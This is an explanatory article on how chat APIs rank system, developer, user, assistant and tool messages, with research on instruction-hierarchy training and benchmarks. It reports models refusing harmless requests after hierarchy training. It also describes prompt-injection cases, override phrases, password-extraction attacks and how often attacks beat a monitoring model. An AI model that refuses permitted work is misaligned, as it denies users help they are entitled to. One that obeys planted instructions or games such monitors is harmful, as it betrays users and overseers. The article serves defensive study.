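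A tool message contains whatever a program returned. If the program fetched a web page, the text was often written by a stranger to both the developer and the user. Giving tool messages authority would let anyone with a website instruct other people's models. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to quoted text. In one example, a developer has the model classify blog comments as spam or not, and one comment promotes a cryptocurrency and includes a note to language models that it is "definitely not spam". Although the comment is inside the developer's message, it has no authority because it is in quotation marks, and the model should classify it as spam.

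Assistant messages are the model's own earlier output. If they ranked as instructions, a model that once misread its task, or repeated a sentence from a hostile web page, would have to follow that mistake or sentence from then on. OpenAI says that lower-level content, including the model's previous messages, should not affect how the model interprets higher-level rules.

OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never generated. Under its rules, these synthetic assistant messages have the same authority as real ones, which is the lowest. If the developer of the zoology tutor inserts an assistant message that reads "I only discuss insects", and a user then asks about owls, the tutor should still answer, because no applicable instruction rules out owls. A developer who wants that limit has to put it in a developer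 message. Likewise, an invented assistant message in which the model agrees to ignore a rule does not suspend the rule.

Sample answers in assistant messages can still work as examples despite their low rank, since the Spec only limits what the model should treat as an instruction. The permission concerns what developers may send as input and doesn't commit OpenAI to continuing an unfinished assistant message, as prefill requires.

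Higher-ranking instructions can give authority to text that otherwise has none. For example, a developer can tell a shop's assistant to follow the style preferences in a quoted passage but ignore anything that affects substance. If the passage asks for a closing thank-you and for free shipping on demand, the assistant thanks the customer but doesn't offer free shipping. OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that users can also delegate authority implicitly. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's AGENTS file, which contains notes for coding agents, even though the assistant reads that file through a tool.

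The model has to judge which case it is in. OpenAI wants it to ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that the user clearly intends and that carry little risk, and ask before following any that could have serious side effects. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently. It should trust an AGENTS file in the current directory more than a file called `stuff.txt` in a downloads folder, and it shouldn't trust a random web page at all. These distinctions are sensible, but they depend on what the user probably meant, so a developer can't predict the outcome as reliably as with the order of roles.

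### A conflict between developer, user and tool

The zoology tutor from the earlier example now has a tool that fetches web pages. The developer message limits it to discussing animals. A user asks which ants grow fungus and also asks for last night's football results. The tutor fetches a page about leafcutter ants, which contains an instruction for any language model to end its reply with a link to a certain address.

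The only relevant rule at the root and system levels is the root rule that text from tools is information by default. Nobody delegated authority to the web page, so the instructions to consider are the developer's limit and the user's two requests. Only the football request conflicts with a higher instruction, the developer's limit. The tutor should therefore answer the question about ants from the fetched page, decline to give the football results and leave out the link.

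Small changes to the case alter the result:

- If the developer message says only "You are a zoology tutor", the outcome is probably the same. OpenAI has a parallel example in which an assistant for a recipe app declines to report sports news, because the request goes against the spirit of the developer's instructions.
- If the developer later sends a second message allowing all topics, it replaces the first, and the tutor may report the results.
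- If the user asks the tutor to carry out the steps on a page, the page gains some authority, but no more than the user has. A step about football would still fail.
- If the developer's software pastes the page into the developer message without quotation marks, the planted line looks like a developer instruction.

In the last case, which is the dangerous one, the model should try to work out where the pasted text begins and ends and treat it as a quotation. OpenAI concedes that without formatting, it can be extremely difficult to tell malicious text from the developer's own. It advises developers to put such material in blocks marked as untrusted where the API offers them, and otherwise in YAML, JSON or XML. JSON and XML need escape characters, and YAML relies on indentation, so the choice depends partly on which is easier to read.

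### Roles and channels in gpt-oss

OpenAI doesn't show how its hosted service encodes these roles. But on 5 August 2025 it released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and published their format, which it calls harmony. Their model card ranks the roles, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. There is no root role, which fits the Spec, since no message can carry root instructions. Any root rules the models follow were learned in training.

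The table shows the ant question in this format, with the tutor's instructions in a developer message. The software supplies the first four rows and the model generates the last two.

| Part | Token sequence |
|---|---|
| System message | opening token, "system", message token, the model's identity, knowledge cutoff, date, reasoning effort and permitted channels, closing token |
| Developer message | opening token, "developer", message token, a heading for instructions, "You are a zoology tutor.", closing token |
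| User message | opening token, "user", message token, the question, closing token |
| Generation prompt | opening token, "assistant" |
| Reasoning | channel token, "analysis", message token, the reasoning, closing token |
| Answer | opening token, "assistant", channel token, "final", message token, the answer, return token |

A channel is a second label that marks the purpose of an assistant message. The analysis channel holds the model's reasoning, which OpenAI advises applications not to show to users because the model was not trained to meet the same safety standard there as in its answers. The final channel holds the answer. The commentary channel holds calls to the developer's functions and tool preambles, which are short notes telling the user what the model is about to do before it makes several calls. Preambles are meant for the user, so an application that shows only the final channel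 loses them.

Several of the Spec's fields have a counterpart here. The header of a tool call names its recipient. The return token ends the whole reply, like an `end_turn` value of true, while an ordinary closing token ends one message and lets the model continue to the next. A separate token ends a tool call and signals the software to run the tool. The role field corresponds less closely. The software supplies the word "assistant" for the first message of a reply, but the model generates it for the second, so the restriction on who sets the role depends partly on training and on the program that reads the output.

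With open weights, reserving the system role also becomes a convention, because whoever runs the model writes both the system and developer messages. The Jinja template that ships with gpt-oss keeps the two apart by default. It writes the system message itself, and if the caller's list begins with a "system" or "developer" message, it puts that text in the developer message. Instructions in code from 2023 therefore end up at the right level without any change to the code, although its author may believe they rank higher than they do.

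Channels complicate prefill in gpt-oss. The generation prompt ends after the word "assistant", where the model would normally choose a channel. Text appended there, such as "The answer is (", ends up where the channel name belongs. The prefill has to start with the channel token, the word "final" and the message token, and the model then answers without reasoning first. Serving programs such as vLLM separate the reasoning from the answer in the output before returning either.

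### The instructions parameter

The Responses API, which OpenAI introduced in March 2025, gives developers two ways to send instructions to OpenAI's hosted models. They can use the optional `instructions` field, or omit it and put a developer message at the start of the `input` list, which holds the conversation. The service places the text of `instructions` at the beginning of the model's context, and it takes priority over the user's text in `input`. OpenAI's reference describes the inserted text as a "system (or developer) message", but under the Spec only OpenAI can issue system-level instructions, so a customer's text ranks at the developer level either way.

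`instructions` apply to only one request. If a developer continues a stored conversation by sending the identifier of the previous response instead of the whole history, the earlier messages carry over, including any developer messages from `input`, but the earlier `instructions` do not.

This makes it easy to change the instructions between requests, for instance to move a caller from a sales assistant to a support assistant without leaving the old rules in the history. But a developer can also lose the instructions by accident. If the developer sends the zoology tutor's limit in `instructions` with only the first request, the model receives the second request with the earlier questions and answers but without the limit. The history still contains the tutor's refusal to discuss football, but as an assistant message it has no authority. If the user asks for the football results again, the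 rules on authority give the model no reason to withhold them.

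## Anthropic's system field and system messages sent mid-conversation

Anthropic's Messages API takes system instructions in a top-level field called `system`, separate from the conversation. The developer of the zoology tutor puts "You are a zoology tutor." in this field, and Anthropic's software renders it before all the messages. The developer normally sends the field again with each request, along with the whole conversation history.

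This works well for instructions that apply to the whole conversation, but badly for those that arise later. Suppose a student has been talking to the tutor for an hour and then starts a timed quiz, during which the tutor should give hints instead of answers. The developer can add a sentence to `system`, but the next request will then cost many times more than usual. Until May 2026, developers had no other place to put a system instruction for Claude models.

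### What a late edit costs

The prompt cache can reuse stored computation only up to the first change in a request. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cache covers tool definitions first, then `system`, then messages, and the match must be exact. Adding one sentence to `system` therefore means the entire conversation must be processed again, even though no message has changed.

Anthropic charges separately for reading from the cache and writing to it. On Claude Opus 5.5, a million tokens of ordinary input cost $4. Writing them to the five-minute cache costs $5, and reading them back costs $0.20.

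Suppose the tutor's session has reached 200,000 tokens, all of them in the cache, and the next request adds 1,000 tokens, including the quiz instruction. If the instruction comes at the end of the conversation, the input costs

200,000 × $0.20 / 1,000,000 + 1,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $0.04 + $0.005 = $0.045

If the developer puts the instruction in `system` instead, the server has to process everything again:

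201,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $1.005

The reply costs the same either way. At the prices of December 2026, the same request on Anthropic's four current models comes to:

| Model | Instruction at the end | Instruction in `system` | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.050 | $2.010 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.045 | $1.005 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.023 | $0.503 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.011 | $0.126 | 12 |

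Most applications can afford one such edit, but putting something in `system` that changes with every request, such as the current time or the number of tokens left, is an expensive mistake. Fifty requests of this length to Opus 5.5 would then cost about $50 in input instead of $2.25. Switching caching off would reduce that to about $40, at $0.804 per request.

The example assumes automatic caching, in which the server stores one entry per request, ending at the last cacheable block. If a developer also sets a breakpoint at the end of the tool definitions, the server can reuse the cached definitions after an edit to `system`. If the tools took up 10,000 of the 200,000 tokens, this would lower the cost of the edit on Opus 5.5 from $1.005 to $0.957, so the extra breakpoint is hardly worth adding.

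The timing of an edit matters more, because a cache entry expires by default five minutes after the start of the last request that used it. If the student takes a ten-minute break, the next request has to rebuild the cache anyway, so editing `system` then adds almost nothing to the bill. On the newest models, though, an edit can also invalidate the model's earlier thinking blocks.

Developers can cause the same loss without editing the field. Switching web search or citations on or off changes the system prompt that Anthropic's software assembles, so the cached messages after it no longer match. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* says that Claude Code, its coding agent, manages its cache automatically. It also says that edits to CLAUDE.md, the file where programmers keep their instructions for the agent, do not apply mid-session.

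### A system message in the middle

With Claude Opus 4.8, on 28 May 2026, Anthropic began to accept system messages inside the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The tutor's developer can now leave `system` alone and append this to the list of messages:

```
{"role": "system", "content": "The student has started a timed quiz. Give hints, not answers."}
```

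Everything before the new message stays the same, so the server reads it from the cache. On the next request, the instruction is part of the stored history.

Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* restricts where a mid-conversation system message can go. It must come directly after either a user message (including one that contains only tool results) or an assistant message that ends with the result of a tool Anthropic runs on its own servers. It must also be the last message in the list or come directly before an assistant message. It can't open the list or separate a tool call from its result. The API rejects any other placement with an error.

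An application therefore can't always pass on an instruction immediately. If the student presses "start quiz" just after the tutor has answered, the application has to wait for the student's next question and insert the instruction after it. The application can send several system messages in a row, and the model receives them as one section.

Anthropic now supports mid-conversation system messages on Opus 4.8 and later Opus models, all Fable and Mythos models from version 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* also lists Sonnet 5 for Amazon's Bedrock service, but Anthropic's list does not include it. Models without the feature return an error, so a developer can check with one request whether a model supports it.

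When instructions conflict, system messages take precedence over user messages. A later system message takes precedence over earlier ones and over the `system` field, but only from that point in the conversation. This resembles OpenAI's rule for messages of equal rank. Once the quiz is over, the tutor's developer adds another message that allows full answers again, because deleting the quiz message would invalidate the cache from that point on. The history therefore accumulates instructions that no longer apply, and the model has to infer from their order which ones are current.

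The developer could also announce the quiz in a user message. Claude would normally follow it, but the message would have only the student's authority, so the student could override it a minute later by writing "the quiz is over, give me the answers". Anthropic recommends the system role for facts and limits that should hold whatever the user asks, such as a new rule for writing database queries or a warning that files have changed on disk. It also suggests using system messages to give Claude standing permission for expensive actions, such as launching many agents at once, then to remind Claude briefly every several turns and tell it when the permission ends.

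Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even when they come in the system role. It therefore advises developers to state what has changed and let Claude act on it. For example, Anthropic expects a message like "Ignore what the student asks for" to be less effective than "The student has started a timed quiz", which gives Claude a reason to hold back answers.

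### Reminders that last one turn

Some instructions need repeating at every step. For long tasks on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends reminding the model, after each round of tool results, to make independent tool calls together. With ordinary system messages, a task of a hundred rounds would leave a hundred copies in the history, and removing the old ones would invalidate the cache.

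Since 1 September 2026, developers have been able to limit a system message to the current turn by setting its `clear_at` field to `next_user_message`. The feature is still in beta. The model receives the message's text only until a user message follows it. After that, the developer still sends the old message unchanged in the list, but it adds no tokens to the model's input.

In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to fix a failing test, and Claude calls a tool to read the test file. The application returns the file's content in a user message and adds a turn-scoped reminder to request independent reads in one turn. Claude then requests two files at once. The application returns both in a new user message, which makes the first reminder drop out. It therefore adds a new copy, so that the model's input again contains exactly one reminder.

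Removing text from the middle of a sequence would normally invalidate the cache. Anthropic avoids this by never caching a turn-scoped message. The API rejects a cache breakpoint on one, and automatic caching puts its breakpoint on an earlier block. On the next request, the server reuses everything up to that breakpoint, then processes the assistant message that followed the turn-scoped message. It would have had to process that assistant message anyway, because the cache holds only input and the message was output until then.

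The savings are small, since a 50-token reminder that piled up over a hundred rounds would add about five cents in cache reads on Opus 5.5. Keeping a hundred copies of the same sentence out of the model's context matters more.

Developers can still go wrong in several ways:

- If a reminder contains the time or a token count, the application must resend the old figure. Updating it counts as an edit to the history.
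- Assistant messages do not clear a reminder. If Anthropic's server pauses a long turn and the application resumes it, the reminder is still there.
- In a sample dialogue that the developer wrote, a turn-scoped message with a later user message after it never reaches the model at all.

### When position counts against the label

Anthropic warns developers not to put tool output, retrieved documents or web pages in a system message, because Claude treats system content as instructions from the operator (the company or person running the application). If the tutor's application copied the web page about leafcutter ants into a system message, the instruction planted in the page would take priority over the student's instructions.

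The one exception is the user's own words. Suppose a programmer has asked Claude to run the tests and fix any failures, and types another request while it is still working. On most models, the application can pass this on in a system message after the next tool result, stating that the user has since sent a message asking Claude to update the changelog as well. Claude can then add the request to its current work instead of switching to a new task. However, the user's words now appear under the operator's label, and only the introductory phrase shows where they came from. A user who knew this could write a message that seems to end the quotation and then continue as if the operator had written it. An application that enforces limits on its users should account for this risk.

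Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 (released on 28 September 2026) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (released on 7 October 2026) to resist instructions planted in tool results, so they may treat a genuine system message placed straight after a tool result as untrusted text and ignore it. For these two models, Anthropic tells developers to put the user's words in a text block after the last tool result, within the same user message.

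Directly after a tool result, models are more likely to follow the user's request under the user label than under the system label, even though the system role ranks higher. This is probably because planted instructions appear in tool results and are often disguised as system notices. A real notice directly after a tool result has nearly the same position and may have similar wording. Its label is different, and only the application can set that label, but the models seem to have learned to distrust the position as well.

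If a model judges a message by its label alone, the operator can reach it at any point, but so can an attacker whose text an application has carelessly pasted into a system message. If the model also considers position, it has some protection against that mistake but may miss real instructions. This conflict is hard to avoid because the API requires a system message to follow a user message, and during a long task most user messages contain only tool results.

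Anthropic's advice solves the problem for the user's words but not for the application's own notices. On Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, such reminders still belong in a system message after the tool results, where the model may disregard them. If a notice concerns a spending limit or a withdrawn permission, the developer should test whether the model acts on it and also enforce the restriction in code.

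### Moving instructions from one API to another

Many applications can switch between providers, using translation software that rewrites their requests to suit each one. OpenAI's API allows system and developer messages anywhere in the conversation. It also converts one label into the other, as a participant explained in *Three flavors of System Messages is a bit too much*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The conversion doesn't move the message.

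Translation to Claude can move the message. Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets developers try its models with OpenAI's client library. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that the layer collects all system and developer messages, wherever they stand, and joins them in the `system` field with a line break between them. After the quiz, the tutor's field would read:

```
You are a zoology tutor.
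The student has started a timed quiz. Give hints, not answers.
The quiz is over. Answer in full.
```

The instructions stay in order, but nothing shows when each one took effect. The full answers from the first hour now look like violations of the rule about hints. If the application sends a request during the quiz, before the third line exists, the history is mostly the tutor doing what its instructions forbid, which may weaken the rule. The compatibility layer doesn't support caching, so moving the messages adds no charge there. Other translation software that moved messages this way while using Anthropic's cache would incur the charge for a late edit every time a system message arrived.

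Requests in Anthropic's format can also fail on other software. Newer versions of Claude Code put system messages in the message list, and Syraxius, in *[Bugfix][Anthropic] Normalize Claude Code system messages*, reported that vLLM's Anthropic-compatible API rejected them before rendering anything. Even if the server accepts such a request, the chat template may not, because some templates, including the official Qwen 3.6 one, accept a system message only at the beginning.

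Users of open-weight models have found different ways around that rule. PolarSPARC's *Claude Qwen3 Jinja* explains how to extract the template from the GGUF file, delete the check and load the edited version in llama.cpp. *buun Qwen3.6 chat template* is a ready-made replacement that renders late system messages. *fix(channel): merge delivery instructions into initial system message* instead changes the software of an agent that replies to Telegram messages. The agent used to add delivery instructions in a system message after the user's message, which caused the error on Qwen 3.5, and the fix moves them to the first system message.

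Merging works for the Telegram agent, whose delivery instructions can apply from the start, but it would not work for the quiz. Editing the template keeps the message in its original position, but the model may then receive an arrangement of messages that was rare or absent in its training, and it may not give the late message much weight. The official template's error is inconvenient, but it at least lets the developer see that something is wrong, whereas Anthropic's compatibility layer changes the meaning of the conversation without raising an error.

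Google's Gemini API, like Anthropic's, has a separate field for system instructions. *Use system instructions to steer the behavior of a model*, a guide from Google's Firebase platform, says the instruction applies to every user and model turn in a request. In Google's newer interface, the server can store the conversation but does not carry the instruction over, so developers have to send `system_instruction` again with each new interaction, according to Google's *Interactions API*. The tutor's developer could change the field when the quiz begins, but the new text would cover the whole conversation. If the developer forgot to resend it, the tutor would lose its instructions, as it can with OpenAI's `instructions` parameter.

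| API or template | Where system instructions go | Can they appear later in the conversation? | What happens when software moves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developer messages in the list, or the `instructions` field | Yes, anywhere in the list | Anthropic's compatibility layer joins them at the front, so a late instruction seems to have applied from the start |
| Anthropic | The `system` field and, on supported models, system messages in the list | Yes, directly after a user message or the result of a tool that Anthropic runs | Merging a late message into `system` hides when it took effect and breaks the cache |
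| Google Gemini | The system instruction field | No, but the developer can change the field for the next request | A late message from another API would apply to the whole request once it is in this field |
| Qwen 3.6, official template | A system message at the head of the list | No, the template stops with an error | Merging a late message into the first one avoids the error but hides when it took effect |

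## Experiments on whether models obey role labels

Rules about where a system message may go matter only if the model gives a system message more weight than the same text in a user message. The chat template adds the role label to the sequence, but training determines whether the label changes the model's behaviour. To measure this, researchers write conversations in which messages with different roles contain conflicting instructions, and count how often the model follows each one.

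A model can fail such a test because it misidentifies which role a piece of text belongs to, or because it identifies the roles correctly but still gives priority to the wrong instruction. The output looks the same either way. Clearer role markers would help in the first case but do little in the second.

### OpenAI's first training method

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI traced several kinds of attack to models' tendency to give text from users and websites the same priority as the developer's system message. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the system message and ignore those that conflict with it, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed otherwise.

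For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish into "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "use 20 lines", and spread the pieces over different roles. The model learned to write the poem it would have written if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority ones. In one training example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the user's text says that the model is now a greeting bot and should output a greeting. The correct answer is "are, output", the verbs in the user's text.

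Wallace and colleagues compared the result with a copy of the model that had not seen these examples. The largest gain, 63%, was in resistance to attempts to extract the system message. Resistance also rose by up to 34% against attacks that the team had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Describing the hierarchy in a system message, without any training, helped much less. But the trained model refused more harmless requests in two tests, one with innocent questions about the system message and one with requests that only looked like jailbreaks.

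### Scores of recent models

McCauley, Kan and Martin of the security company HiddenLayer ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each (*IH-Benchmark*, 2026). In some conflicts, the user asks for something that the system message forbids. In the others, the user's request is harmless, but a tool result contains an instruction that interferes with it. On average, the models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of cases and the user's request over the tool result in 69.6%. In control conversations without a conflict, they succeeded more than 96% of the time, so lack of ability explains few of the failures.

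| Model | System message upheld against the user | User's request upheld against a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning effort) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score also calls for some caution, because McCauley and colleagues wrote their scenarios in advance, whereas a real attacker can see what fails and try something else.

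The type of rule made a large difference. Models obeyed a ban on a specific tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. They resisted 80.3% of planted instructions that asked them to disclose information, but only 49.8% of those that asked them to change the language or format of the answer. If models went only by the role label, they should resist harmless instructions in a tool result as often as dangerous ones. The difference suggests that they partly recognise dangerous requests by their content, which safety training would also teach them to do.

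Firmer wording improves obedience. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, average obedience to the system message rose from 78.3% to 93.2% for direct requests. A detailed warning about tool results raised resistance to planted instructions from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the benefit varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%.

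Earlier models did much worse on similar tests. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on tasks such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan. The system message might require at least ten sentences and the user message fewer than five. The models followed such a rule 75% to 91% of the time when no other rule conflicted with it. When the two messages conflicted, the models obeyed the system message in only 9.6% (Qwen 2.5 7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of cases. All six also favoured lowercase over capitals, whichever message asked for it.

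*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on nine tasks, including translation, password checks and tool use. When instructions in different roles conflicted, GPT-4o's average score fell from 91.9 to 70.0 and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 92.3 to 14.0. But Llama had already lost 13.5 points when the instructions agreed and were only split across several messages, so part of its low score reflects trouble with the format. Models also lost points for asking which instruction to follow, though a developer might welcome that question.

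### What the label adds

A high score doesn't prove that a model uses the label. The system message comes first, so a model that simply favours the earliest instruction would also do well. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, controlled for this by running each conflict a second time with both instructions in the user message. They call the difference the System Authority Delta:

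delta = share of conflicts won by an instruction in the system message − share won by the same instruction when both are in the user message

A model that ignores the label should score about zero. Across 41 kinds of conflict, such as JSON against plain prose, Gemma 4 31B scored +0.45 and gpt-oss-20b scored +0.20. Gemma 3 27B scored +0.02, which is expected because its template has no system role. Four models scored below zero, though one, Gemma 4 E2B at −0.03, was close enough to zero to count as ignoring the label. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score, −0.29, and followed the system message in a tenth of all conflicts.

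A score as low as Llama's is hard to explain if the model simply ignored role labels, because moving the instruction into the system message did change its behavior, though in the wrong direction. But the move also put the instruction further from the reply, so Llama may have been reacting to the distance rather than the label.

Geng and colleagues have better evidence that models can rank instructions when told how. They numbered the two constraints and told the model which to follow in a conflict. Llama 3.1 70B then obeyed the higher-ranking constraint in 75.8% of cases, up from 14.2% when it had only the roles to go by. With this guidance in the user message instead of the system message, the figure was 79.7%.

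Balp-Straffon and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations just before its reply to predict which instruction it would follow. Their predictions were 97% accurate, compared with 80% when they used only the type of conflict and the wording of the prompt. This doesn't show that the model represented who gave each instruction, because a model that is about to answer in prose has to represent that choice somehow, whoever asked for prose.

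The researchers then added a fixed vector to the activations, which raised obedience to the system message from 13.2% to 53.0% across four kinds of conflict. If one vector strengthened the system message whatever its content, the model would have to represent the roles. But in two of the four conflicts, JSON against prose and past against present tense, the vector worked with the instructions one way round and failed when the researchers swapped them between the roles. It may therefore have pushed the model towards a particular format rather than towards the system message. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, similarly found that vectors meant to restore the system message's authority strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed more likely to follow, and that even random vectors increased compliance.

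### Task, position and style as substitutes for the role

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training like OpenAI's teaches a model to distinguish roles at all. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' data. The test prompts contained instructions to refuse certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice, followed by an instruction to ignore these constraints. The model should follow that last instruction only if it is in the system message, where it comes from the developer.

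The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 100% and 74%. Training therefore made the model less sensitive to the role, probably because it learned to react to the wording of an override wherever it appeared. The 99.2% rate alone would be weak evidence of this, because refusing is a defensible response to a system message that sets a rule and then cancels it.

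After fine-tuning on about 2,300 examples, Llama 3 8B gave largely the same answers when Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages. It had learned to treat certain types of task, such as grammar checks, as instructions instead of relying on the role labels. Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this tendency, but the model then relied on position and obeyed whatever was closest to the beginning of the text. On a password-checking task, it resisted every attack until the researchers put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the actual instruction. Its success rate then fell below 50%. Many real system messages open with this kind of sentence.

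Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the style of text also affects how a model internally represents its role. They placed the same passages of web text between each role's markers and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to identify the role. Because the text was the same each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probe to gpt-oss-20b's activations on a conversation about gardening. It gave tokens from the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text.

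When text written by real users was marked as tool output, probes on four open-weight models still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output. These probabilities also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, attackers' instructions in a web page succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated them least like user text and 70% of the time when it rated them most like user text.

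Ye and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is a failure of perception, in which the model mistakes planted text for the user's. Their results support this for text that imitates another role. The IH-Benchmark results also fit, since models that rely on style and known attack patterns would miss harmless-looking instructions. But a linear probe shows only that style and markers overlap in the part of the activations it reads. The model could encode the markers separately elsewhere and fail to use that information. The largest model Ye and colleagues probed has 120 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may differ.

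The same probes rated text as less system-like the later it appeared in the sequence, and adding system markers did not change this. This effect would weaken system messages sent late in a conversation, though a model trained on such messages may handle them better.

### Marking every token

Role markers stand only at the edges of a message, so a token in the middle of a long web page carries no mark of its own. Several researchers have tried to give it one. A language model begins by looking up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, look up a second embedding for the token's role and add the two:

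input for a token = E_token[token] + E_role[role]

The role is a number from 0 to 3, and the model learns the role embeddings during fine-tuning. The word "ignore" therefore enters the model as a different vector in a system message than in a tool result, whatever the style of the surrounding text. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a related method that represents instructions and data in different subspaces of the embedding space so that later layers can distinguish them.

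Wang and colleagues credit role embeddings with strong results against standard attacks, but suggest testing them with controls like their own, which can distinguish learned roles from memorised attack patterns. They tried a simpler method, which changes the position number that every token already has. They left the numbers in the system message unchanged and added a fixed amount, for example 512, to those in the user message. If the system message ends at position 8, the first user token then has position 521 instead of 9. This keeps the order within each message but puts a wide gap between the two.

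They tested this on attacks from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to make a model reveal a password or grant access. The table shows the share of attacks that each model resisted after training on the original examples, without the swapped ones.

| Attacks | Llama 3 8B, normal positions | Llama 3 8B, with gap | Gemma 2 9B, normal positions | Gemma 2 9B, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
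| Gandalf, summarisation | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped most against extraction and slightly hurt Llama on one set. Training only the delimiter embeddings helped much less, raising Llama's score on extraction from 33% to 35%, for example. On ordinary inputs, the models with the gap did about as well as the others.

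Only someone who can train the model can use these methods, so a customer of a hosted API has to wait for the provider to adopt them. The methods also rely on the application to label its input correctly. If a developer pastes a web page into the system message, every token of that page receives the system mark.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

OpenAI has meanwhile improved its training data. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start from a formal definition of obedience. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies and Cᵢ the set of replies that satisfy the i-th role, counting down from system. Then:

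Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Each role's instructions narrow the set of acceptable replies, unless that would leave none. Taken literally, this rule means the model would ignore a user's whole request if any part of it conflicted with a higher role. Under the Model Spec, the model ignores only the conflicting instruction.

The exercises are simple. In some, a higher-ranking message sets a rule, such as including the word "kiwi", and a short program checks whether the reply follows it. A second model without safety training writes a lower-ranking message that conflicts with the rule, tries it on the model in training, and revises it whenever the attack fails, so the attacks become harder to resist as the model in training improves. Other exercises train the model not to refuse needlessly. In one, the higher-ranking message contains a password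 and labels it as not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal the password.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini in this way, and its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 83% to 95% on conflicts between developer and user, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer. In a separate test where the higher-ranking message allowed what the user asked, the model complied 90% of the time, compared with 91% before training, so it had not simply learned to refuse whenever a password came up.

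Training lowered the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 in ordinary conversation from 71% to 66%. When Guo and colleagues left out the exercises against needless refusals, robustness rose slightly further, to 95.7%, but the model's helpfulness score in safety tests was 61.3% instead of 77.3%. A provider could therefore improve its score on a hierarchy benchmark by making its model less useful.

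Another approach is to have the model reason about the ranking before it answers. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026), Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues trained several families of models to do this and reported gains of about 20 percentage points when instructions conflict.

### Relying on the system message for security

A model that sometimes disobeys can still be part of a secure application, as long as other safeguards catch its failures. Wallace and colleagues described their training as a complement to measures such as asking the user to approve certain actions. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini, let them refine their attempts, and offered a bounty for success. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and in 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model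 checked each reply for violations, the figure fell to 7.1%.

The monitor reduced successful attacks by only about 40%, perhaps because it is a copy of the same model and shares some of its weaknesses. Repeated attempts also make a successful attack more likely. With the monitor in place, about 0.2% of individual attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance independently, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.998ⁿ, which passes one half at around 350. An attacker with a script can make that many attempts in an afternoon. However, successes probably cluster on the easier tasks, so some rules would hold for much longer and others would fail sooner.

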